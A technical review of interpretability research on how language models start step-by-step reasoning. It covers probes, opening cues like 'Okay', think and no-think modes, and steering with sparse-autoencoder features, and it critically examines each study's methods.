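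They also sampled ten responses to each problem. The lengths varied so much that even an ideal prediction from the prompt would have missed by about 30 to 35 tokens. The prompt therefore sets a typical length, and how far a response departs from it depends on what the model happens to write.

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the remaining length at every token of the response. In Qwen3-4B, the prediction rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at the comparison tokens. If the model has a plan, it seems to revise it when it backtracks. But the researchers matched the comparison tokens by position and not by word, so the probe may have learned that "Wait" tends to come before more text.

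These probes probably detect largely how difficult a question is. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear and nonlinear probes on activations from before the response were about equally good at predicting how hard people find a question. Predicting the model's own success was harder when it reasoned at length. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for a nonlinear probe.

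### Questions that call for reasoning or recall

A model's activations might also reflect whether a question needs reasoning or recall. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that require reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?", with questions that require a memorised fact, such as the capital of the USA. At each layer of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the two groups' mean activations on the last token of each question.

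The reasoning set included grade-school math in several languages, and the recall set included factual questions and a Chinese humanities exam. For MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning), and the researchers split the questions at 0.5.

One direction per model separated the two sets across subjects, languages and question formats. On MMLU-Pro, a question's projection onto the direction had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's score of 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral. Some of this correlation is expected, because the same scores had helped to define the direction. A direction that perfectly separated two equal groups but ordered the questions randomly within each group would also give a correlation of about 0.75. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary, which is better evidence for a gradual scale.

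Hong and colleagues steered the models by adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on recall questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other two. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 15.5 points, with the largest on MMLU-Pro reasoning questions in Gemma. However, the researchers, not the model, set the sign from the known question type and the strength by tuning on separate examples.

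They also selected 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose projection did not match GPT-4o's score. Pushing the activations to the other side corrected 21% of the answers. Since every answer in this group was already wrong, any disturbance that changed some answers could have raised accuracy but not lowered it.

A test with GSM-Symbolic is more convincing. This benchmark changes the numbers in grade-school math problems so that a model can't answer them from memory. Subtracting the direction reduced accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, as expected if the models had memorized some of the originals and the direction helped them calculate.

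The direction concerns what a question requires, and the models gave short answers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help with deliberate, written-out reasoning. To show that it helps start a reasoning trace, researchers would have to add it while a model answers an ordinary question and see whether the model begins to write out steps. Later experiments do this with single features.

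### Where an opening word gets its effect

The first words of a response can decide whether a base model reasons at all. The previous section mentioned that fixing two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The first of these tokens is a full stop with a blank line, and the second is "Okay". Wang and colleagues separate two ways in which such an opening can matter:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c),$$

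where $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the opening and $y$ the rest of the response. The first factor is how likely the model is to write the cue, and the second is what it writes afterwards. Reinforcement learning mostly changed the first. It raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65, while the base and trained models' predictions stayed similar after the first two tokens when both read the same text.

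"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, the more specialised text that the model sees late in its training. To test whether an "Okay" cue makes Olmo's activations more like those from reasoning traces, the researchers collected 48,496 layer-24 activations from 12,738 training documents of eight kinds. They then took activations from Olmo's responses and found the ten most similar training activations for each one. At the "Okay" cue, 92% of these matches came from reasoning traces, compared with 59% without a cue. About 1,000 tokens later, the shares were 71% with the cue and 64% without.

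Starting with "To" instead moved the activations towards expository mathematics, and 5% of those responses contained a checking phrase, compared with 97% of those starting with "Okay". Even when the activations resemble text about reasoning, the model may not reason. The opening "Problem" moved the activations towards documents about how to approach problems, but accuracy was only 6.3%. In one example, the model restated the task and listed the steps without carrying them out.

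These similarities could still be a by-product, so Wang and colleagues repeated part of Olmo's mid-training with three versions of the same 10 billion tokens. The base mix was unchanged. The rename mix replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The redirect mix did the same and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when the researchers supplied the opening word after a blank line.

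| Opening | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

With the base mix, the opening "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After renaming, the same opening led it to solve the actual problem, and the share of neighbours from reasoning traces rose from 36% to 79%. The model still used "chicken" for the bird in ordinary sentences. Accuracy without a supplied opening also rose, but by far less, and the researchers didn't establish why it rose. A full run on 100 billion tokens gave the same result, with "Chicken" reaching 76.9%.

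"Okay" kept its effect after renaming, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training. But the probability that the model would write "Okay" on its own fell from 0.15 to about five in ten million. Only the redirect mix removed the effect, by teaching the model that "Okay" introduces a new question.

The same method works on an instruction in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. "Think step by step" gave 14.9% in the same model. A phrase therefore doesn't need to describe reasoning to trigger it.

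An opening cue therefore seems to work through a learned association with a kind of document. This may not apply to DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, which several earlier studies used. Wang and colleagues found that none of the openings they tried was an effective cue for its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The base model's training data may contain fewer reasoning traces with a common opening. If so, distillation would have had to teach the association.

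### Why the same cue fails in other positions

If the cue depends on an association, the text before it should matter too. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo's responses. Accuracy was 69 to 71% when they inserted it in the first or second paragraph, but 23 to 30% in the third to sixth, below the 38% without a cue.

The activations moved towards reasoning traces at every position, but the shifts at later positions didn't last. In the second paragraph, "Okay" raised the share of neighbours from reasoning traces by 86 percentage points at the cue, and the increase was still 30 points after 128 tokens. In the fourth paragraph, an initial increase of 44 points shrank to 4 within 16 tokens. The later shifts may fade because the earlier paragraphs have already established another kind of document, or because the response already contains an answer. The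 experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Ordinary web pages show the same brief effect. When a paragraph begins with "Okay", 79% of the neighbours at that word come from reasoning traces, but the share falls to 5% within eight tokens. Most of the initial resemblance therefore comes from the word itself. Anyone looking for an internal sign that reasoning has begun should check whether it persists after the opening words.

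SmolLM3-3B is the clearest case of a word whose effect depends on its position. In its training data, most mathematical reasoning traces have "Okay," immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained the model on a redirect mix that associated "Okay" with questions at the start of ordinary paragraphs. Afterward, accuracy was 2.4% when "Okay" followed a blank line and 25.0% when it followed the reasoning marker. The model had learned to continue the same word differently depending on its context.

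DeepSeek-R1 nearly always starts its reasoning with "Okay,", and its opening phrase seems to act as an extension of the prompt. Goodfire found that steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and that steering worked only after the model had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire also saw attention sinks, which it describes as tokens with unusually strong activations, towards the end of that phrase. In other models, these normally appear at the very start of the response.

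They hypothesize that the phrase was so common in training that R1 treats it as part of the prompt and begins its real response afterwards. They had not studied the effect systematically, and early steering might fail for other reasons, such as the stock opening being too predictable to disturb. But if the hypothesis is right, the first visible word of a trace doesn't reliably mark when reasoning begins. A feature active before R1's "Okay" might reflect only the format of the conversation.

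### How cleanly models switch reasoning off

Some models have an explicit switch for reasoning. Qwen3 models, for example, write a reasoning trace in think mode, while in no-think mode an empty reasoning block precedes the answer. If entering reasoning were a single on-off decision, no-think mode should remove the behaviors that come with reasoning.

An opening word can largely override the switch between think and no-think modes. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from three years of the AIME competition. Accuracy was 21.3% in no-think mode and 71.6% in think mode. When they added "Okay" after the empty reasoning block used in no-think mode, accuracy rose to 55.3%, and the count of "wait" across all responses rose from 447 to 19,360, about half the count in think mode. With "Okay" and no reasoning markers, accuracy was 72.7%, about the same as in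 think mode, so the empty block partly counteracts the effect of the word.

Yang and colleagues also measured which opening token the later text attends to most. In Qwen3-8B's think mode it was "Okay", but in a model trained on traces that begin "We need", it was "We". Attention alone doesn't show that a token causes anything, but the difference fits the idea that models learn their cues from training data.

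Reasoning habits also appear in no-think mode without an added cue. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in Qwen3-8B's output, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no think mode, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Average length: think / no-think / Qwen2.5 | Total reflection words: think / no-think / Qwen2.5 |
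|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,384 / 958 / 703 | 83,703 / 646 / 0 |
| AIME24 | 11,395 / 4,062 / 1,729 | 12,184 / 184 / 0 |
| GPQA | 7,451 / 1,365 / 775 | 66,152 / 616 / 0 |

Reflection words were 20 to 28 times rarer in no-think mode than in think mode, after adjusting for length. They did still appear in no-think mode, as in one answer where the model broke off with "Wait — this is not correct" and then gave a wrong result.

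The researchers also used GPT-OSS-20B to check the no-think outputs of three Qwen3 models, and it detected visible reasoning in 92 to 100% of them. That figure probably overstates the leakage, because their example prompt includes the instruction to "reason step by step", which would make an ordinary chat model show its working too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also an imperfect comparison because it is older and weaker.

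They got around the second problem by training matched models themselves. Starting from the same Qwen2.5 model, they trained one version only on direct answers and another on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning traces. On MATH500, the direct-answer version averaged 430 tokens, never used a reflection word, and had an accuracy of 53.1%. In no-think mode, where it was supposed to skip the reasoning, the mixed version averaged 2,971 tokens, used 64,622 reflection words in total, and had an accuracy of 77.4%. So the traces clearly influenced how the model answered even in this mode. On AIME24, however, the mixed version used only one reflection word in no-think mode, so the leakage depends heavily on the problems.

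In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, the training recipe that best reduced reasoning in no-think mode used more data and a larger share of direct answers, took direct and step-by-step answers from different questions, and taught the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Compared with standard training, it cut reflection words in no-think mode on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522 and average length from 1,085 to 585 tokens.

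The same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then tried separating the modes inside the network. *Path-Lock Expert* gives each layer two feed-forward blocks, one for each mode, and keeps the attention blocks shared. The control word in the prompt selects one set of blocks for the whole response. On AIME24, a Qwen3-4B model with this design used 0.35 reflection words per no-think answer, against 6.01 for the same starting model trained with the earlier recipe. Its answers were about half as long, and no-think accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. Much of the leakage seems to come from feed-forward blocks that serve both modes. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that changes to feed-forward blocks account for most of a distilled Qwen model's hesitation words.

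Counting reflection words can also miss reasoning. The released Qwen3-4B averaged only 0.17 reflection words per no-think answer on AIME24, fewer than the redesigned model, but its answers averaged 12,506 tokens. Subtracting no-think activations from think activations to find a feature for entering reasoning may therefore compare two ways of writing out a solution, and the difference could come largely from words like "Okay" and "wait".

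## Single features that start step-by-step reasoning

In *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also compared a model's activations when it was told to answer directly and when it was told to think step by step. They compared only the first generated token, which excludes most of the vocabulary of a written solution. They then increased the activation of the features they had found to test whether the model would work through a problem even when told to answer directly.

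The experiments used six chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, two sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma 3. All six can write out steps on request, so the experiments concern how a model starts reasoning step by step rather than how it backtracks.

### Choosing features by activation, then by effect

Each model answered 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, under both prompts. The direct prompt for Gemma, for example, ends with "Give me the answer directly without explanations." The researchers passed the residual stream from one middle or late layer through a sparse autoencoder. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model they used a layer-19 dictionary published by Goodfire, in which about 91 features are active at a time. They scored each feature $k$ by how much its average activation at the first generation step differed between the prompts:

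$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(z_k^{\text{steps}}(x) - z_k^{\text{direct}}(x)\Big),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions. They kept the features with the largest differences in either direction. Averaging over the whole response, or taking the maximum, worked less well.

They then steered with each candidate alone on training questions and kept those that consistently helped. This screening matters because a difference in activation doesn't reliably predict what an intervention will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such differences don't in general determine even the direction of the effect. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard method ranked highest barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked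 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Arad and colleagues found that discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful on a standard benchmark.

The screening also limits what the results can prove. He et al. chose features that improved answers to GSM8K training questions, so we would expect an improvement on GSM8K test questions. Using separate test questions rules out a fluke of the training set, but it doesn't show how a feature helps. The feature could improve answers by starting a reasoning process, weakening the instruction to be brief, or just changing the first word.

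### Raising a feature without losing the rest of the activation

He and colleagues steer a feature's raw value $a_k$, the number that the encoder computes before it applies ReLU or a similar function $\phi$:

$$\tilde a_k = a_k + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[|a_k|\big], \qquad \tilde z = \phi(\tilde a).$$

The expectation is the feature's average raw size, so the strength $\alpha$ is roughly comparable across features. The formula adds to the raw value instead of multiplying the activation, so it can switch on a feature that was at zero. For example, with invented numbers, if $a_k = -0.5$, the average size is 0.4 and $\alpha = 15$, the new raw value is 5.5, and a ReLU feature goes from 0 to 5.5.

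The steered features then have to go back into the model. Replacing the residual stream $h$ with the decoder's output would also discard everything that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. So the researchers decode the features with and without steering and add only the difference:

$$\tilde h = h + \big(\mathrm{Dec}(\tilde z) - \mathrm{Dec}(z)\big).$$

The decoder is linear, so if only feature $k$ changes, this reduces to

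$$\tilde h = h + (\tilde z_k - z_k)\,d_k,$$

which is ordinary steering along the feature's direction $d_k$. In the Qwen models the change may be less tidy. Their dictionaries keep only the 192 strongest features at each token, so raising one feature can push another out.

The configurations list one feature for each of the two Llama models, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model, so the paper's abstract is accurate only for the Llama models when it describes steering "a single reasoning-related latent feature". Steering strengths range from 15 to 25, except for Qwen3-4B, where the strength is 70.

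### Large gains on school mathematics

He et al. steered the model only at the first generation step. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
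| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Steering produced most of the gain that step-by-step prompting did. The gap between the two was smallest in the Qwen models and was 22 points in the larger Gemma model. On a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, steering raised accuracy by 5 to 27 points in five of the six models. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from an already high 94.0% to 93.6%.

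A control in the appendix makes it unlikely that strong steering with just any feature would have the same effect. In ten runs, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B with randomly chosen active features from the same layer. Accuracy averaged 26.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so none of the ten came near 73.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the chosen feature had been selected by comparing candidates. If one feature in 25 had a large effect, ten random draws would miss all such features about two times in three. It would be fairer to screen a batch of random features on the training questions and test the best one.

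The steered models still wrote out reasoning steps, without being asked to, and their GSM8K responses were between 4 and 40 times as long as the unsteered direct ones. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) nevertheless counts steering results of this kind as evidence that reasoning happens in a model's internal states and not in its written steps.

It's also unclear why the steered responses were so much shorter than those to the step-by-step prompt, at least in the Llama models. He and colleagues say their results are consistent with the autoencoder partly separating reasoning from the tendency to write it out, though they don't claim a full separation. A simpler possibility is that the prompts caused the difference. A steered model is still told to answer without explanation, while the step-by-step prompt for Qwen and Gemma asks for three numbered stages. Testing a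 prompt that asks for brief steps, without steering, would show how much of the reduction in length comes from the feature.

### A reasoning mode or a different first word

The researchers describe the feature as a trigger for a reasoning mode. In their appendix, they report that steering makes "Let" the first word of the response. A response that begins with "Let" will probably continue as something like "Let's calculate", and the model may then reason step by step without further influence from the feature.

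Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, showed that the first token of an answer can affect whether a model reasons step by step. They gave Google's PaLM 2 a question with no instruction to reason, started its answer with each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn, and had it continue with the most likely token at every later step. In one problem, the model had to find the price of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second one is 40% off. With the most likely first token, it immediately gave the wrong answer, "$60.00". With the tenth most likely, it began "We can calculate the price" and reached the right answer, $64, after several steps.

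Wang and Zhou raised GSM8K accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2% without changing any activations, by choosing among the ten responses according to how confident the model was in its final answer. Branching later was often less useful, because the model rarely recovered once it had written a wrong number.

Steering at the first step can affect the rest of the response in two ways. It changes the word the model writes, and it leaves a changed activation at that position, which attention blocks in the layers above can read at every later token. To separate these effects, one could force the opening word "Let" without steering in one run, and in another steer but force the word the model would have written without steering. If the first run reached about 73% in Llama-3.1-8B and the second stayed near 24%, the feature would work by choosing the opening word. The opposite result would be good evidence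 for a lasting internal state.

Another possibility is that the feature makes the model less likely to follow the instruction to be brief. The direct baseline is low largely because the prompt tells the model not to show its working, so any feature that made the model disregard that instruction would bring the working back. One of the paper's examples is compatible with this explanation. On a question that calls mostly for recall, the steered model remarked that step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary and then answered. Steering apparently pushed it to discuss its method even where there was nothing to work out.

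### No consistent gain on GPQA

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering raised accuracy in two models, by 1 and 3 points, and lowered it in four, by up to 9 points. He and colleagues suggest that GPQA doesn't rely much on multi-step reasoning. They point out that step-by-step prompting didn't help there either; it did worse than direct prompting in all six models.

The response lengths suggest a different reason, which is that a length limit may have cut most responses off before they reached an answer. Step-by-step responses to GPQA averaged 510 tokens in Qwen3-4B, with a standard deviation of only 12, and 508 in Qwen3-0.6B, both close to 512. Five of the six models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page lists higher scores on the same benchmark with step-by-step reasoning, 50.5% for the 70-billion-parameter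 Llama model against 19.7% in this study, and 31.8% for the smaller Llama model against 20.7%.

So reasoning probably does improve scores on the benchmark when the model has enough tokens to finish. This fits an appendix result in which steering improved GPQA accuracy in a distilled DeepSeek model. The same limit may have lowered the Qwen models' step-by-step scores on GSM8K, where responses averaged 400 tokens or more. If so, steering matched step-by-step prompting in those two models partly because the limit had lowered the prompting scores.

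The limit can't explain why the Llama models' steered responses to GPQA were so short, averaging only 43 and 47 tokens. The standard deviations were more than twice those averages, as one would expect if most responses were just an answer and a few were long. The feature reliably made these models write out steps for a word problem, but it seems to have done so only occasionally for a multiple-choice science question. Whether reasoning starts therefore still depends heavily on the prompt.

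### Overriding the no-think instruction

The direct prompt for the Qwen models asks for a single sentence and ends with the instruction that switches them to no-think mode. Steered models still wrote out several steps. He et al. take this as a sign that the feature acts on the model's internal computation rather than on how it complies with the prompt.

But the prompt in He and colleagues' appendix has only the written instruction, without the empty reasoning block that normally comes with no-think mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen's developers trained the models to answer directly after that block. Steering therefore overrode only a written instruction, at the point where the model could still begin with either reasoning or an answer. The effect can't be due to reasoning that leaks into no-think mode without steering, because unsteered responses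 from Qwen3-4B averaged only 32 tokens in this test. Repeating the test with the empty block in place would show whether steering can override that too.

### When the feature is active without steering

He et al. tracked the steered features in the two Llama models as they answered GSM8K questions. Activation peaked within the first few tokens, faded quickly, and was higher with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. A feature that triggers reasoning should show this pattern. The fading is more informative than the early peak, because the researchers selected the features for a difference at the first token, which made early activity likely but didn't require fading. However, a feature for opening phrases would also fade.

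Other prompts that invite reasoning, such as "Explain how you get the answer" and "Solve the problem carefully", also activated the feature in Llama-3.1-8B, some of them more strongly than the step-by-step prompt. So the feature doesn't depend on one particular wording. The researchers then wrote an imitation prompt, which asked the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything, and then give the answer. This prompt activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did.

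The imitation prompt rules out a feature that simply follows connectives or long answers, but not one that prepares a particular opening. A model often begins with "Let" when it is about to solve a problem, and probably does so less when it is only restating one. Applying the logit lens to the feature's direction would quickly show whether it promotes that word.

The more serious problem is that the feature seems to be active only rarely. The researchers recorded its highest activation in the first 20 tokens of each response. These peaks averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct one, and the correlation between activation and prompt was 0.14. The researchers call this association strong. It is unlikely to be zero (p = 0.006), but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

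With the step-by-step prompt, the standard deviation was 0.41, four times the mean. If the feature were either off or on at one fixed level, it would have been on in about one response in 18. Yet the model solved 79.3% of GSM8K problems with that prompt, so step-by-step prompting must usually work without much contribution from this feature. He and colleagues conclude that steering and prompting activate the same underlying mechanism, but these figures suggest that the two may often produce written reasoning through different mechanisms.

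Activation also had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.02 among the step-by-step responses). The researchers explain that a feature that only starts the reasoning needn't affect its quality. They give the same explanation for the small gains from steering under the step-by-step prompt, where most GSM8K scores rose by less than 2 points and the largest rise was under 5. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma-3-4B, whose score on the logical deduction task rose from 50.0% to 80.8% when they added steering to the step-by-step prompt.

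### Comparison with a dense direction

To see whether the sparse autoencoder was worth using, He and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means direction from activations on the last token of the prompt. They call this direction dense because it isn't limited to a few features.

| Model | GSM8K: direct / dense / features | BBH: direct / dense / features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% / 68.4% / 73.3% | 50.8% / 56.0% / 61.6% |
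| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% / 34.6% / 60.0% | 83.2% / 83.6% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% / 16.2% / 74.0% | 59.6% / 59.6% / 65.6% |

The features outperformed the dense direction in every case, but in Llama the dense direction achieved 90% of their gain on GSM8K. The comparison also favored the features, because the researchers steered with each candidate feature and picked the best ones, but had only one dense direction and tuned only its strength.

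A different dense direction can do much better. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged activations over all token positions, including generated text, for about 300 questions under two similar prompts. Adding the resulting vector once, while Llama 3 8B was processing the prompt, gave 79.15% on GSM8K, compared with 73.90% for step-by-step prompting. They report no score for the model with neither steering nor a step-by-step prompt, so we can't tell how much the vector added. In their example from Mistral 7B, the unsteered model already wrote out steps but got them wrong. Still, the result is reason to doubt that only a sparse feature can isolate the signal.

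*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering individual features in Gemma 3 12B produced no gains and mostly losses.

### What suppression damages

To test whether such features are necessary, He and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the step-by-step prompt and subtracted the contributions of its top 25 features at layer 29, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. They tuned the strength of the subtraction separately for each benchmark.

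| Benchmark | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt, 25 features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.5% (32 tokens) | 61.1% (421) | 12.1% (479) |
| BBH | 83.2% (13) | 98.8% (458) | 62.8% (401) |
| GPQA | 32.8% (8) | 18.8% (510) | 21.7% (476) |

The researchers infer that the features contribute to reliable reasoning, and that length alone isn't enough for it. But if suppression had only kept the model from entering reasoning, the model should have answered directly, with short responses and an accuracy of about 34.5% on GSM8K. Instead it wrote long responses and scored far lower. On the logical deduction task, it also scored 20 points below its own direct answers. So suppression must have damaged something the model uses even without written steps, such as reading the question or doing the arithmetic.

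The GSM8K figure may also partly reflect unfinished answers. If the limit there was also 512 tokens, an average of 479 means that a large majority of the suppressed responses probably reached it. For example, if the finished responses averaged 350 tokens, about 80% were cut short. A response stuck in a loop would count as long-form writing without reasoning, even though the intervention had only broken the text. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem when they subtracted hesitation features at full strength from a reasoning model.

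The appendix includes a random-feature control for steering but not for suppression, where it matters more because removing any 25 active features at every token might hurt a 4-billion-parameter model. Suppressing equally active random features would measure this general damage. Suppressing the chosen 25 under the direct prompt would be even more useful. It would show whether the features are part of the calculation itself, in which case direct accuracy would also collapse, or specific to written reasoning, in which case it would hold steady. To test whether the features start the reasoning, one would suppress them only at the first step, where steering works.

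### Different features from different datasets

He and colleagues repeated the search on GPQA and the logical deduction task. Features found on GPQA didn't improve performance on GPQA, but they did improve performance on the other two benchmarks, as features found on GSM8K did. A trigger specific to arithmetic would be unlikely to transfer this way.

However, the lists of candidates had little in common. The researchers measured the overlap between the top 25 features from each dataset by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear on either list.

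| Pair of datasets | Overlap | Shared features out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and GPQA | 0.11 | 5 |
| GSM8K and BBH | 0.09 | 4 |
| GPQA and BBH | 0.28 | 11 |

With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, two random lists of 25 would almost never share even one, so the overlap isn't accidental. But at least 14 of the 25 features in every comparison depend on the dataset. The two multiple-choice benchmarks share the most features, so some of the shared features may respond to the question format. Steering with only the few features that appear on every list would test whether they cause the transfer. If they do, they are the best candidates for a general trigger. If features that appear on just one list work equally well on the other benchmarks, there are probably many ways to push a chat model into writing out its steps.

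## Do the features track reasoning or only its vocabulary?

A feature that starts written reasoning may do so simply by making an opening word such as "Let" more likely. Any feature found by comparing reasoning text with other text raises a similar doubt, because the two differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), makes the strongest case for this doubt. In six models, they took the features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary text and tested whether something other than reasoning could explain when those features were active. None of the features they examined met their criteria for tracking reasoning.

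### What would count as a reasoning feature

Some studies choose features by vocabulary. According to Ma and colleagues, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) defined a set of reasoning words and looked for features that are selectively active on them. Such features may be useful for steering. But activity on "wait" can't count as evidence that a feature represents backtracking if the researchers chose the feature for that activity.

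Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it is not active on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or another style.

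A genuine backtracking feature would be active on "Wait, 17 times 4 is 68, not 64" in the multiplication trace from the first section, and also on "17 times 4 is in fact 68, so that total is too low". It would be inactive on "Please wait by the entrance", an example from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a sparse dictionary might keep only the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect word features. They model the activation vector of a reasoning passage as

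$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is a cue direction that all reasoning passages share, such as one for "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between passages, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, with mean zero, expected squared length 1, and equal variance in each of $n$ other directions.

The dictionary in this model has one feature for each direction, so without a sparsity penalty it could rebuild $h$ perfectly. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best solution moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops any coefficient smaller than that. The cue's coefficient only falls from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. For the varied part, the expected squared length that survives is at most

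$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so 64% of its squared length remains. If the varied part has 100 dimensions, its coefficients are typically about 0.1. Only about one in 22 is larger than the cut-off of 0.2, and those shrink too, so about 1% of the squared length remains. In 400 dimensions, the typical coefficient is 0.05, and less than 0.01% remains.

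The theorem is about stability and does not require $v_1$ to represent a word. If all backtracking passages shared an internal signal of doubt, that signal would survive as easily as "wait". Words have an advantage only if the reasoning has no common component, which is the claim in dispute.

The result doesn't depend on sparsity either. Because $g$ averages to zero, the mean of $h$ over many reasoning passages is just $a v_1$, so a difference of means would also discard the varied part. Under these assumptions, any search for a single shared direction finds the cue. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, which are better evidence.

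### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

To find candidate features, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages from each of two sets of reasoning traces, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. They took another 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They cut every passage to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept up to 100 features with the largest standardised difference in highest activation between reasoning and ordinary text.

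They then found the words and short phrases on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages, for example by putting three words at the front. They tried eight ways of inserting them and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect. In the table, a large effect is a rise in activation of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and "any effect" is a rise of at least 0.2.

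| Model and layer | Mathematics: large / any effect | General questions: large / any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66% / 89% | 39% / 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% / 45% | 33% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% / 77% | 25% / 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% / 83% | 26% / 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% / 56% | 1% / 43% |

In the 14 main combinations, 45 to 90% of candidates showed some effect, and across all 22, 43 to 96% did. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that Ma and colleagues measured on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 measured on reasoning text.

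Many of the effects are small, especially in the Gemma 2 models. The researchers compared the altered passages only with unaltered ones, so part of a small rise could come from inserting words of any kind. Testing passages with random words inserted would show how much. The large effects are harder to dismiss, and almost half of the mathematics candidates in the distilled Llama model that Troitskii and colleagues studied show them.

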